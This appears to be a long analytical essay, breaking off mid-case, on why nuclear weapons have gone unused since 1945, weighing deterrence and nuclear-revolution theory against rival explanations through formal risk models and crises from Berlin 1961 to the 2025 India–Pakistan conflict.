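# Mutual vulnerability and the theory of the nuclear revolution as an explanation of nuclear non-use

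## What non-use is and what the deterrence explanation claims

Nuclear non-use is the absence of any nuclear attack in war since August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), a history of American decisions about the bomb, Nina Tannenwald counts any dropping or launching of a nuclear weapon as use, except in a test. Governments have tested nuclear weapons, threatened one another with them and built alliances around them, but none of this is use in her sense. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) notes that non-use has lasted eight decades.

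Few people expected nuclear weapons to go unused for so long. In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most. At the height of the arms race in the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, Tannenwald notes, and military plans and alliance commitments on both sides assumed that commanders might fire them. The United States and the Soviet Union went through grave crises over Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973. Armies that find a weapon useful in one war usually use it again in the next, so the long period of non-use needs an explanation.

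### Retaliation, vulnerability and damage limitation

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines are the standard example. If Soviet missiles had destroyed every American missile silo and bomber base in 1967, the US Navy would still have had most of its 41 Polaris submarines hidden at sea, according to figures that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, gave in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that September. Each submarine carried sixteen missiles, so a single surviving submarine could have fired at sixteen Soviet cities.

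A second-strike force depends more on whether weapons can survive an attack than on how many there are. A state with a thousand missiles in the open, all within an enemy's reach, may have no second-strike force at all. McNamara applied the same distinction to the attacker, using "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just the ability to shoot first.

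Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each of two rivals can devastate the other even after being attacked first. How much destruction counts as devastation is a matter of judgment. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, recount that McNamara's Pentagon decided in the early 1960s that a retaliatory attack had to be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Planners estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. They chose that level of destruction mainly because more warheads would have added little damage, and they had not assessed how much loss Soviet leaders would accept. Their estimates were also based on blast and largely left out fire. Later calculations that included fire found that killing a fifth of the population would take about 70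 one-megaton weapons in the Soviet Union and only 40 in the United States. The prospect of far less destruction would presumably make most leaders hesitate, though nobody can measure how much less.

A state that does not want to be vulnerable can try to reduce the harm that a rival's retaliation could do, which strategists call damage limitation. It can launch a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons and the command system that would launch them, and then use missile defences to try to shoot down whatever the enemy still fires. If the enemy has 100 warheads, for example, and the strike destroys 90, ten can still be launched. If defences stop half of those, five arrive. The same performance against 2,000 warheads would let 100 through. If each had a yield of one megaton, that would be more than twice the number thought enough to kill a fifth of all Americans.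 Glaser and Fetter write that as Soviet forces grew larger and harder to destroy in the 1960s, and it became plain that they could defeat any defence the United States might deploy, official US doctrine dropped damage limitation as a mission, although the Pentagon went on buying weapons suited to it.

Deterrence and damage limitation are easy to confuse because the same missiles can serve both. Deterrence aims to influence the enemy's decision to attack, while damage limitation acts against the enemy's weapons. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of McNamara's views, distinguishes the two. In this account, the United States needed an unmistakable ability to destroy an attacker's society and, in case deterrence failed through accident or miscalculation, some means of limiting the harm to itself and its allies. The two aims also conflict,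 because one side's damage limitation weakens the other side's deterrent. McNamara made this case against missile defences to a bemused Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) includes the episode in its collection of declassified documents on strategic stability in the middle of the Cold War.

### From the American monopoly to nine nuclear states

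The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American nuclear forces stayed far ahead through the 1950s. Soviet leaders could have done terrible harm to the United States in those years, but they could not count on having enough weapons left to do so if the Americans struck first.

The change shows up in secret studies by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small body that from the mid-1950s estimated each year, for the president, what an American–Soviet nuclear war would do to both countries. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the declassified summaries. In the 1958 study's scenario, a Soviet attack with 553 weapons left fifty million Americans dead. The subcommittee still expected the balance of strength afterwards to favour the United States,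 whose retaliation would all but eliminate the Soviet Union as a world power. According to a special study of 1959, the assumption that the United States would prevail would become questionable once the Soviet Union had a force of long-range missiles. In the 1962 report, the United States still had the advantage, whether the war began with a Soviet or an American pre-emptive attack.

A year later the advantage had gone. The subcommittee concluded in 1963 that neither country could come out of a full nuclear exchange in any year from 1964 to 1968 without very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States launched first. President Kennedy was briefed that September and concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

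The finding about an American first strike is the relevant one for dating mutual vulnerability, because it concerns what Soviet forces could do after absorbing an attack. But 1963 is a convenient, approximate date. The subcommittee was making projections, and in earlier reports it had already projected tens of millions of American deaths while judging the "net balance" favourable to the United States. A president who cared about the number of dead rather than which country ended up stronger might have thought the United States vulnerable several years earlier.

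Soviet forces became harder to destroy over the 1960s. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara pointed to a new Soviet missile, the SS-11, which was kept in widely spaced silos hardened against blast. He took this as a sign that Soviet leaders wanted to protect their forces against an American first strike, and he advised that American planners take this into account. By 1967 Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist active in arms control, was describing a "condition of mutual deterrence", which he called an unpleasant code to live by but one that had worked.

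Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads. The last treaty limiting their long-range forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China has roughly 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state.

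The nine nuclear-armed states form thirty-six pairs. Many of these pairs are allies or have no quarrel, and mutual vulnerability certainly does not hold in all the others. An explanation based on mutual vulnerability therefore covers only some of the pairs, though a larger share than in 1955.

### The deterrence explanation and its rivals

According to the deterrence explanation, fear of retaliation is enough to account for non-use. A leader considering a nuclear attack on a state with a second-strike force must expect a nuclear attack in return. McNamara said deterrence means "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor". No territory, victory or revenge is worth the loss of one's own cities, so the leader holds back. The rival's leader reasons the same way. The explanation requires only that leaders want their countries to survive and believe that retaliation would come. They don't have to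 think nuclear weapons are wicked, trust the other side, or even dislike war.

The theory of the nuclear revolution, which Bernard Brodie's early writings anticipated and Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis later developed, starts from the same condition and goes much further. In *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books by critics of the theory, Avey (2023) traces it to the impossibility of military victory between two states with secure second-strike forces. If neither can win, major war between them makes no sense, and there is little point in racing for more weapons, fighting over strategic territory, or collecting allies to tip the balance. The critics mainly object that nuclear-armed states, above all the United States, have kept competing in these ways. Yet they all concede that major war between such states has become less likely, so one can reject most of the theory and still accept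 the deterrence explanation.

Other scholars explain non-use differently.

- The nuclear taboo: people have come to share a belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, whatever the military gain.
- A prudent tradition: leaders hold back because breaking a long habit of restraint would damage their reputation and invite others to follow.
- Lack of military use: commanders have seldom had a target that nuclear weapons would have dealt with better than conventional ones.
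- Luck: accidents, false alarms and reckless decisions could have led to a nuclear attack, and happened not to.

These accounts are more compatible than their labels suggest. Tannenwald, the best-known advocate of the taboo, accepts that luck played a part. She claims that no adequate explanation can leave out the taboo, but not that it explains most of non-use. The deterrence explanation is easier to refute because it is a claim that one cause is sufficient. A single well-documented case in which leaders had no retaliation to fear, had a military reason to use the bomb and still refused would show that deterrence does not explain all of non-use.

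### Three claims and the evidence for each

Writers on nuclear non-use often conflate three claims that need separate support: that nuclear-armed rivals do not use nuclear weapons on each other, that such rivals do not fight major wars with each other, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons on anyone, including states that have none. This is perhaps because all three claims fit the record since 1945.

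Fear of retaliation bears directly on nuclear attacks between rivals, but it bears on major conventional war only if leaders also fear that such a war would turn nuclear. The first two claims are therefore in tension, because confidence that nuclear weapons will stay unused can make a conventional war look safer to start. At Kennedy's briefing in September 1963, as the National Security Archive recounts, the subcommittee's director, General Leon Johnson, said that nuclear war was impossible if rational men controlled governments. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was sceptical and argued that if both sides believed that neither would use nuclear weapons, one of them would be tempted to push the other beyond what it could tolerate. Avey accordingly treats inadvertent escalation, a slide to nuclear use that no leader intended, as essential to the claim about major war.

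The claim is also only that rivals avoid major war. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again, briefly, in May 2025, which would refute a claim that rivals never fight but does not refute this one. In the 2025 conflict, Indian forces hit air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles before both governments took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

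A state without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate in kind, so fear of retaliation explains restraint against it only where a nuclear-armed ally might retaliate on its behalf. The United States lost tens of thousands of soldiers in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and much of the support for the rival explanations comes from wars like these.

Evidence on any of this is hard to find. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy as hard to measure and at times contradictory, and attributes some of the sharper scholarly disputes to that difficulty. Tannenwald notes that it is very hard to establish why something did not happen, and non-use coincided with other features of the Cold War that might have produced it: a world divided between two great powers, settled spheres of influence in Europe, and no conventional war between the major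 powers. The absence of conventional war poses the greatest problem. If the superpowers had fought a long conventional war without using nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation would be the obvious reason. Since they never fought, they may have had little desire for war of any kind. The political scientist John Mueller even calls nuclear weapons irrelevant to the long peace, arguing that industrial countries had begun to lose interest in major war after 1918.

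Force calculations can establish whether two rivals were in fact mutually vulnerable in a given year, and so whether the deterrence explanation can apply to them. An analyst compares the attacker's weapons with the victim's and estimates how many of the victim's warheads would survive to retaliate, much as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee did. The calculations do not show what the leaders believed, and they have almost no bearing on attacks against states without nuclear weapons.

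Evidence of leaders' beliefs has to come from case histories. Minutes and memoirs from crises can show whether leaders held back from a nuclear attack, or from a conventional war, because they feared retaliation. Wars against non-nuclear opponents are even more useful for examining the claim that nobody uses nuclear weapons on anyone, because leaders in those wars have little or no fear of retaliation and their other motives are easier to see. However, leaders give their reasons with an audience in mind, and historians have few decisions to study.

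Statistical studies cover more cases but can address fewer of the claims. To examine the claim about major war, researchers can compare how often pairs of states with nuclear weapons fight and how often pairs without them do. Avey describes the results as mixed. The same method is almost no help with the two claims about nuclear attack, because the number of such attacks since 1945 is zero for every pair of states, and a comparison cannot explain an outcome that never varies.

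Experiments can provide variation that history lacks. A researcher can tell some participants that the enemy is able to retaliate and others that it is not, then compare how willing each group is to use nuclear weapons. The target can be a nuclear rival or a state with no nuclear weapons. The participants are usually members of the public, or officials playing a game, and their choices are hypothetical.

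Theory can settle whether the claims follow from the premise of mutual vulnerability. If two states are mutually vulnerable and their leaders want to survive, it may follow fairly directly that neither will launch an all-out nuclear attack. The conclusion that they will avoid conventional war follows less directly, and depends on how leaders judge a risk that neither side fully controls.

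## The argument from assured retaliation to restraint

The idea that fear of retaliation could keep the peace is almost as old as the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb's design, called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A government that destroys its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own has gained little by attacking first. It might empty its cities as the attack began, but it could not move its factories, and evacuating earlier would prompt the enemy to evacuate too. Even the winner would suffer far more destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat. Brodie concluded that even a guaranteed victory would not be worth that much destruction.

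Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, or even a belief that there was a good chance, because a leader has to decide on a forecast: "The prediction is more important than the fact." He did not think the bomb's existence alone would prevent war, since a government that could use it without fear of retaliation would have every encouragement to attack. Peace would depend on striking power that could survive an attack, and Brodie considered securing that power the first task of American security policy. If both sides had it, it would matter relatively little which of them had more bombs.

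### From stalemate to a theory of world politics

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser built a much larger theory on this foundation, starting from the idea of stalemate. In earlier wars a country protected its cities by winning, since an enemy without an army could do it no more harm. Winning no longer protects them if the enemy has a second-strike force, because that enemy can lose every battle and still destroy the victor.

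The stalemate also has to last, because if either side expected to break out of it within a few years, both would have good reason to start an arms race. Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), and Glaser, in *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990), thought a breakout very unlikely. They regarded mutual assured destruction (MAD), the form of mutual vulnerability in which each side can destroy the other's society, as "a fact, not a policy". According to *Variable MADness* (2025), a critique of the theory, Glaser argued that a modest investment in retaliatory forces could offset a very large investment in the means of destroying them, so two rich and technically capable rivals would always find it worthwhile to restore the balance.

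The critique is that the Soviet Union stopped being such a rival. By the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had been spending 16 to 18 percent of its national output on defence since at least the late 1970s, probably at least double the American share. It had also fallen behind in quiet submarines, stealth and technical intelligence. According to *Variable MADness*, Soviet leaders feared that they could not keep up. The spending figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure the burden of trying to match the United States in every kind of weapon, and assured retaliation requires much less than that. But Jervis and Glaser did assume that hiding weapons would stay cheaper than finding them, and the logic of deterrence does not guarantee this.

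If neither side can win, the outcome of a dispute depends on which side will run more risk. Jervis expected this to favour the side defending what it already has, because people usually fight harder to keep something than to acquire it. That was also true before 1945, but a stronger army could then make up for a weaker will. But both sides may think they are the defender. *Just Like Yesterday?* cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who pointed out that one side's innocent deterrence can look like coercion to the other.

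Jervis inferred that the superpowers would stay at peace, have few crises and seldom press a bargaining advantage to the limit. He also expected the status quo to be fairly easy to maintain and political outcomes to depend little on which side had the larger forces. The theory also implies that a state need not fight a preventive war against a growing rival, because the rival cannot turn its growth into victory. For the same reason, the state can accept a trade agreement that benefits the rival slightly more. Waltz was relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons because he expected new nuclear states to face the same constraints as the old ones.

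The predictions rest on different assumptions. Crises will be rare only if the rivals roughly agree on what the status quo is, and arms racing will end only if leaders believe the stalemate will last. The superpowers may have kept competing because they doubted that it would.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

A leader considering a first strike is making a bet. Suppose the strike disarms the rival with probability p. Success brings a gain G, failure brings retaliation at a cost D, and leaving the rival alone brings nothing either way. On average, the strike pays if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

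p > D / (D + G)

If G is 1 and D is 100, the strike must have a better than 99 percent chance of success. These figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If retaliation were only twenty times as bad as success was good, the threshold would still be about 95 percent, and no general could honestly promise that for an operation nobody has attempted.

The calculation changes if the leader also fears that the rival will strike first. Suppose that waiting carries a 20 percent chance of an attack, which would also cost D. The expected value of waiting falls from zero to −20, so the threshold for a first strike falls to 0.8 × D / (D + G), or about 79 percent. A strike with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe is now the better choice, even though the leader has no more to gain from the rival than before.

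Daniel Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, when he wrote *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking first looked better than waiting, and called this threshold the "critical risk". With the figures above, a leader who has a 90 percent chance of disarming the rival should expect a loss of 9.1 from striking, so the critical risk is about 9 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the critical risk is just under 50 percent. If there is no chance of disarming the rival, the leader gains nothing by striking first even when an enemy attack is certain. Ellsberg worried about low critical risks because warning systems sometimes produce ambiguous alarms, and a leader with a low critical risk might rationally act on one.

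When a state's weapons can survive an attack, its rival has a low p and little reason to strike. The state therefore has less to fear from waiting.

Not every addition to an arsenal has this effect. Ellsberg considered a proposal to place unprotected, immobile and slow-to-launch American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy them on the ground, so they would barely reduce the appeal of a Soviet surprise attack. But they would be very useful in an American first strike, so Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting. The critical risk would fall on both sides, and the missiles would weaken the deterrence they were meant to strengthen. Ellsberg preferred Polaris submarines, which would add little to an American first strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling had already asked whether such fears could reinforce each other, with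 each side more likely to attack because it thinks the other is afraid.

Peace can also become less attractive. The inequality assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting unless its rival attacks, but the government may be losing a conventional war or facing an uprising. If holding back means a certain loss of 30, and we ignore the risk of an enemy first strike, a nuclear strike needs only about a 69 percent chance of success to be the better choice. Ellsberg listed these pressures among the ways deterrence might fail. He drew on the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's point that a badly damaged American force might inflict less destruction than the Russians had suffered in earlier wars. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter complained that Western journalists exaggerated the difficulty of a Soviet surprise attack and greatly underestimated the difficulty of retaliating after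 one.

### Cost and credibility

A threat can deter because carrying it out would do terrible harm, or because the other side is convinced that the state making it would follow through. Most threats need some of both, but advocates of deterrence have disagreed about whether severity or credibility is harder to achieve.

Waltz thought that deterrence depends almost entirely on how much harm retaliation would do. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, he contrasted nuclear with conventional weapons and called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that "not much is required to deter" and that a low probability of a highly destructive reply is enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that even less harm would deter. He wrote in 1969 that a decision that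 brought even one bomb down on one city would be a catastrophic blunder.

The inequality partly supports them. Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim does nothing and loses D if the victim retaliates. The attacker should expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation exceeds G / (D + G). With G at 1 and D at 100, that threshold is about 1 percent. If leaders reason this way, a government can deter an attack by leaving some doubt about whether it would retaliate, without convincing anyone that it would.

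Schelling and the strategist Herman Kahn were less sure that even a small doubt would remain. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation against Soviet aggression. Critics pointed out that after a limited Soviet move the United States would have to choose between surrender and suicide, and Soviet leaders might reasonably expect it to choose surrender. Kahn wanted defences that would make the threat less suicidal to carry out. Schelling looked for ways a government could commit itself so that backing down would be difficult.

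Low-yield precision weapons show how much depends on this disagreement. The B61-12, an American guided bomb, has a minimum yield of 0.3 kilotons, compared with 300 kilotons for the warhead on a Minuteman III missile. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used Minuteman warheads, but might kill as few as 700 if it used precise low-yield weapons.

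Larkin and Goddard describe three positions on how small nuclear weapons affect the likelihood of nuclear use. The first holds that leaders are deterred by the harm they expect, so small weapons make use more likely because leaders have less to fear from using them or from a reply in kind. The second holds that deterrence is weak mainly when rivals doubt a threat to retaliate. On this view small weapons make use less likely, because a government could retaliate with them without destroying itself, and its rivals know this. The third holds that small weapons change little, since leaders would still fear escalation to all-out war.

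Suppose that retaliation with precision weapons would leave the attacker 2 units worse off instead of 100. An attack that would gain 1 unit if unanswered then has an expected loss only if the chance of retaliation exceeds one in three. If precision weapons replaced the threat of massive retaliation, they would have to make retaliation much more likely to deter as well. If they supplemented that threat, they could add to deterrence, provided that leaders thought a small exchange might escalate. Nobody has good evidence on what leaders would think, and Goddard says that nobody knows how precision weapons will affect nuclear non-use.

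### Why believe a suicidal threat?

Suppose that a state destroys one of its rival's air bases with a small nuclear weapon. The rival's cities and most of the attacker's arsenal are still intact. If the rival's leaders order massive retaliation, they will lose their country, whereas if they do nothing, they will have lost only an air base. The attacker knows this too. Secure second-strike forces on both sides make the threat of massive retaliation even less credible, because carrying it out would be suicidal for either side.

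The objection is weaker for an all-out attack. The victims would have little left to protect, and anger or standing orders might lead them to retaliate even if calculation would not. The attacker would have to bet its own survival on the restraint of people whose cities it had just destroyed. Brodie asked only for a good chance of retaliation, which seems easy to grant in this case, but this reasoning does not answer the objection for a limited strike.

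The best-known explanation of how a threat of nuclear retaliation can be credible is what *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, first published in 1960) calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government cannot credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose, but it can credibly do things that might start one by accident, such as putting its forces on alert or continuing to fight. In a serious crisis, messages arrive late and commanders have to guess what the enemy is doing. The victim of a limited strike only has to stay in the conflict while the danger to both sides grows, rather than choose suicide, and an attacker has to consider that danger before striking.

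Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gave this reasoning a formal treatment. He defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of disaster. A state that accepts a risk r, knowing that the rival will then give way, can expect (1 − r) × w − r × d. Backing down is worth −s. The largest risk worth accepting is therefore:

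R = (w + s) / (w + d)

In the model, a defender that would gain nothing new by prevailing, lose 20 by backing down and lose 100 in a nuclear war has a resolve of 20 percent. A challenger that would gain 10 by prevailing, lose nothing by backing down and lose 100 in a nuclear war has a resolve of about 9 percent. If both governments know which is more resolute, the challenger never starts a crisis, because it expects the defender to outlast it. The side defending the status quo therefore has the advantage that Jervis attributed to it.

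In Powell's model, crises occur only when the balance of resolve is unclear. He compares them to an auction in which states bid risks instead of money. Both let the danger rise until one finds it too great and quits. By then, both have run the risk that the loser was prepared to accept. States stop well short of their full resolve because holding out longer makes the rival more likely to yield but does not guarantee it. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Deterrence can still fail in this model, even when leaders make no mistakes in their reasoning.

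Limited retaliation is another answer to the problem of the air base. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modelled states that inflict limited damage to make the threat of further damage believable. The victim could destroy a comparable base, which would not be suicidal, and leave the attacker uncertain about what would follow. The results suggest that states would prefer relatively small, less destructive options. The prospect of such retaliation gives a would-be attacker a reason to hesitate, but the model is less reassuring as an account of non-use because it describes how two rational governments might fight a limited nuclear war.

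Jervis and Glaser argued that the risk of inadvertent escalation extends deterrence to conventional war. A government that is sure neither side would choose to start a nuclear war may still fear that a large conventional battle could lead to one. Its troops might overrun a unit armed with nuclear weapons, or its bombs might hit radars that the enemy needs to detect a missile attack.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that great wars begin in this way. According to RJISSF, an online forum on international security, he argued that the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of the July Crisis of 1914. If the statesmen of 1914 knew what they were choosing, the theory loses its main example. Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could run out of control, although Powell thinks later research on nuclear accidents and command systems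 has supplied much of it. Deterrence, however, depends more on what leaders believe than on whether they are right. Trachtenberg concluded that senior American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding in cold blood to start one.

### The stability-instability paradox

Dean Rusk worried that confidence in nuclear peace would tempt one side to push the other too far, a problem strategists call the stability-instability paradox. A state with a strong conventional army might seize a strip of its rival's territory, reasoning that its own nuclear weapons cancel out the rival's and that the rival would not risk its own destruction over so little land. Glenn Snyder described the paradox in the 1960s, and Jervis discussed it in his criticism of American nuclear strategy.

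Schelling's argument implies the opposite, because a seizure can be dangerous even if the rival would never choose suicide. Which argument holds depends on how likely a limited war is to escalate to disaster. If the chance is 5 percent and the disaster would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss from escalation is 5. That should deter a seizure of land worth 3 but not one worth 10. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the land worth 3 becomes tempting as well. The paradox is therefore strongest where leaders think they can keep a war limited.

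Simple models of brinkmanship leave out the fighting and ignore the size of the armies. Powell includes both in a later paper, where using more military force improves the challenger's prospects but also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article, similarly models states that fight a conventional war over something they both want, at the risk of accidental escalation to a nuclear exchange. In these models, mutual vulnerability can limit the scale of a war without preventing it.

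The theory needs leaders who are careful enough to be frightened by a small risk of disaster, but who have imperfect control over their forces, since otherwise the risk would not exist. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that a government can sometimes gain a little credibility by seeming not to have everything under control. But it then has to live with the danger that produces that credibility. If twenty crises each carried the 1.5 percent risk in Powell's example, the chance of at least one nuclear disaster would be about 26 percent. Better locks on weapons and better communications between capitals would reduce that figure, but they would also make limited wars somewhat less frightening to start.

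The theory's explanation of non-use therefore overlaps with the explanation from luck. Where deterrence works through the risk of accident, some of the restraint comes from dangers that could have ended in nuclear use. Deterrence of an all-out surprise attack depends much less on luck, because the victim could retaliate deliberately.

### Five conditions for restraint

Mutual vulnerability can be expected to produce restraint only if five conditions hold.

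1. The harm must be unacceptable to the leader who makes the decision. Bundy thought that the loss of one city would be enough, while Wohlstetter feared that a weak reply might not deter a government that had survived terrible wars before. The answer also depends on what the leader expects to lose by holding back.

2. The victim must be able to inflict this harm after suffering the first move. That takes someone able to give the order as well as weapons that survive.

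3. Both sides must know this. A secret retaliatory force deters nobody until its existence becomes known, and a rival that wrongly thinks it can destroy a force may try to do so.

4. Both sides must be able to recognise the forbidden act and tell who committed it. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. Brodie thought it inconceivable that the attacker's identity could stay unknown, partly because the world then had only two or three powers of the first rank. He was far more worried about a state that secretly kept the bomb after everyone else had given it up, and he wanted any system of international control to have safeguards that were almost 100 percent effective. It is harder to deter an act that differs only by degrees from what a rival already tolerates, because neither side can be sure when the threat applies.

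5. Neither side can be about to escape. If one expects to become invulnerable soon, the other may prefer to fight while it can still retaliate. A partial escape can be dangerous too. If missile defences halved the cost of disaster for the defender in the earlier example, from 100 to 50, its resolve would double from 20 to 40 percent, and it would push harder in a crisis. Powell concluded that an American missile defence, unless it was extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States for this reason.

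## Crises between nuclear-armed rivals

Fear of retaliation should be easiest to observe in a crisis, when leaders have a reason to fight and must decide how far to go. The relevant facts in each case are whether the weaker side could have retaliated, whether leaders mentioned retaliation when they held back, and how much fighting there was.

### Berlin 1961 and Cuba 1962

In June 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to end Western rights of access to West Berlin, a Western-held enclave deep inside East Germany. NATO could not have defended the city with conventional forces, so the American commitment to it depended on a threat to use nuclear weapons first.

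Soviet long-range forces were small. By September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied whether a small surprise bomber attack could destroy the Soviet long-range force on the ground, and thought it had a fair chance. That month General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would probably reach the United States even if the Americans struck first. Soviet medium-range missiles could also have destroyed much of Western Europe.

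American officials thus seriously examined a first strike, which they would have had little reason to do if the Soviet Union had had a secure second-strike force. Uncertainty about whether the Soviets could retaliate still made a strike a bad risk. Khrushchev closed the border around West Berlin in August and dropped his deadline in October. Later that month, American and Soviet tanks faced each other for about sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city, then withdrew without firing.

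A year later the United States still had an enormous lead, which McNamara afterwards put at roughly 5,000 strategic warheads to 300. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, in a recorded White House conversation, Kennedy dismissed the military importance of the new Soviet missiles in Cuba: "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He was speaking privately to advisers who wanted to know how much the missiles mattered, so the remark is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech would be. Khrushchev was equally direct with Fidel Castro, who had urged him to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. He replied that this would have started a thermonuclear war in which the United States would have suffered enormous losses, but so would the Soviet Union and its allies.

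The only combat death came on 27 October, when a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. American plans called for an attack on the missile site in such a case, but Kennedy held off. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles the next day in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

In both crises a few surviving weapons seem to have been enough to restrain a much stronger rival, as Bundy would have expected. But uncertain retaliation also helped cause the Cuban crisis, since Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to make up for his shortage of weapons that could reach the United States. Soviet forces in Cuba also had about a hundred short-range nuclear warheads that could have devastated an invading force. These warheads had no deterrent effect because the Americans planning an invasion did not know about them.

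### Border fighting in 1969 and 1999

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a chronology by the political scientist Christopher Clary, counts only three episodes of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear-armed states: the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969, the Kargil War of 1999 and the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025. Clary leaves out the 2020 brawls on the Indian–Chinese border, in which more than twenty soldiers died but nobody used a firearm.

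China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. In March 1969 its troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the two armies fought there twice that month, killing dozens. China's few missiles and bombers might have reached cities in Soviet Asia but not Moscow, and a Soviet first strike might well have destroyed them all. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear installations. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and border talks opened the same month.

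The evidence that fear of nuclear retaliation held the Soviet Union back is thin. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that those in the military who opposed a strike worried mainly about an endless war against China, a country too large to defeat with a few bombs. His account is second-hand, but it suggests that Soviet leaders might have held back even if China had had no nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders clearly did not trust their small arsenal to protect them.

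Kargil is harder for the theory to explain because both sides had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and India fought until July to remove them. More than a thousand people probably died. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, Kargil is the only conflict that the widely used Correlates of War dataset counts as a war between two nuclear-armed opponents. Mark Bell, one of the critics the paper reviews, argues that a stronger nuclear posture had made Pakistan bolder.

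India won back the heights without widening the war, and its government ordered the air force not to cross the Line of Control. Avey thinks this restraint probably came partly from fear that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, either by deliberate decision or without authorisation. Pakistan delegated control over its weapons to lower levels, which made unauthorised use more likely if India attacked more widely. He attributes Pakistan's withdrawal mostly to diplomatic isolation and Indian success on the battlefield. Deterrence may therefore have kept the war small, although it didn't stop Pakistan from starting it.

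### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, and Pakistan denied it. On 7 May India struck nine places it described as terrorist sites, two of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province, and deliberately avoided military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that day, and Clary found evidence for as many as four.

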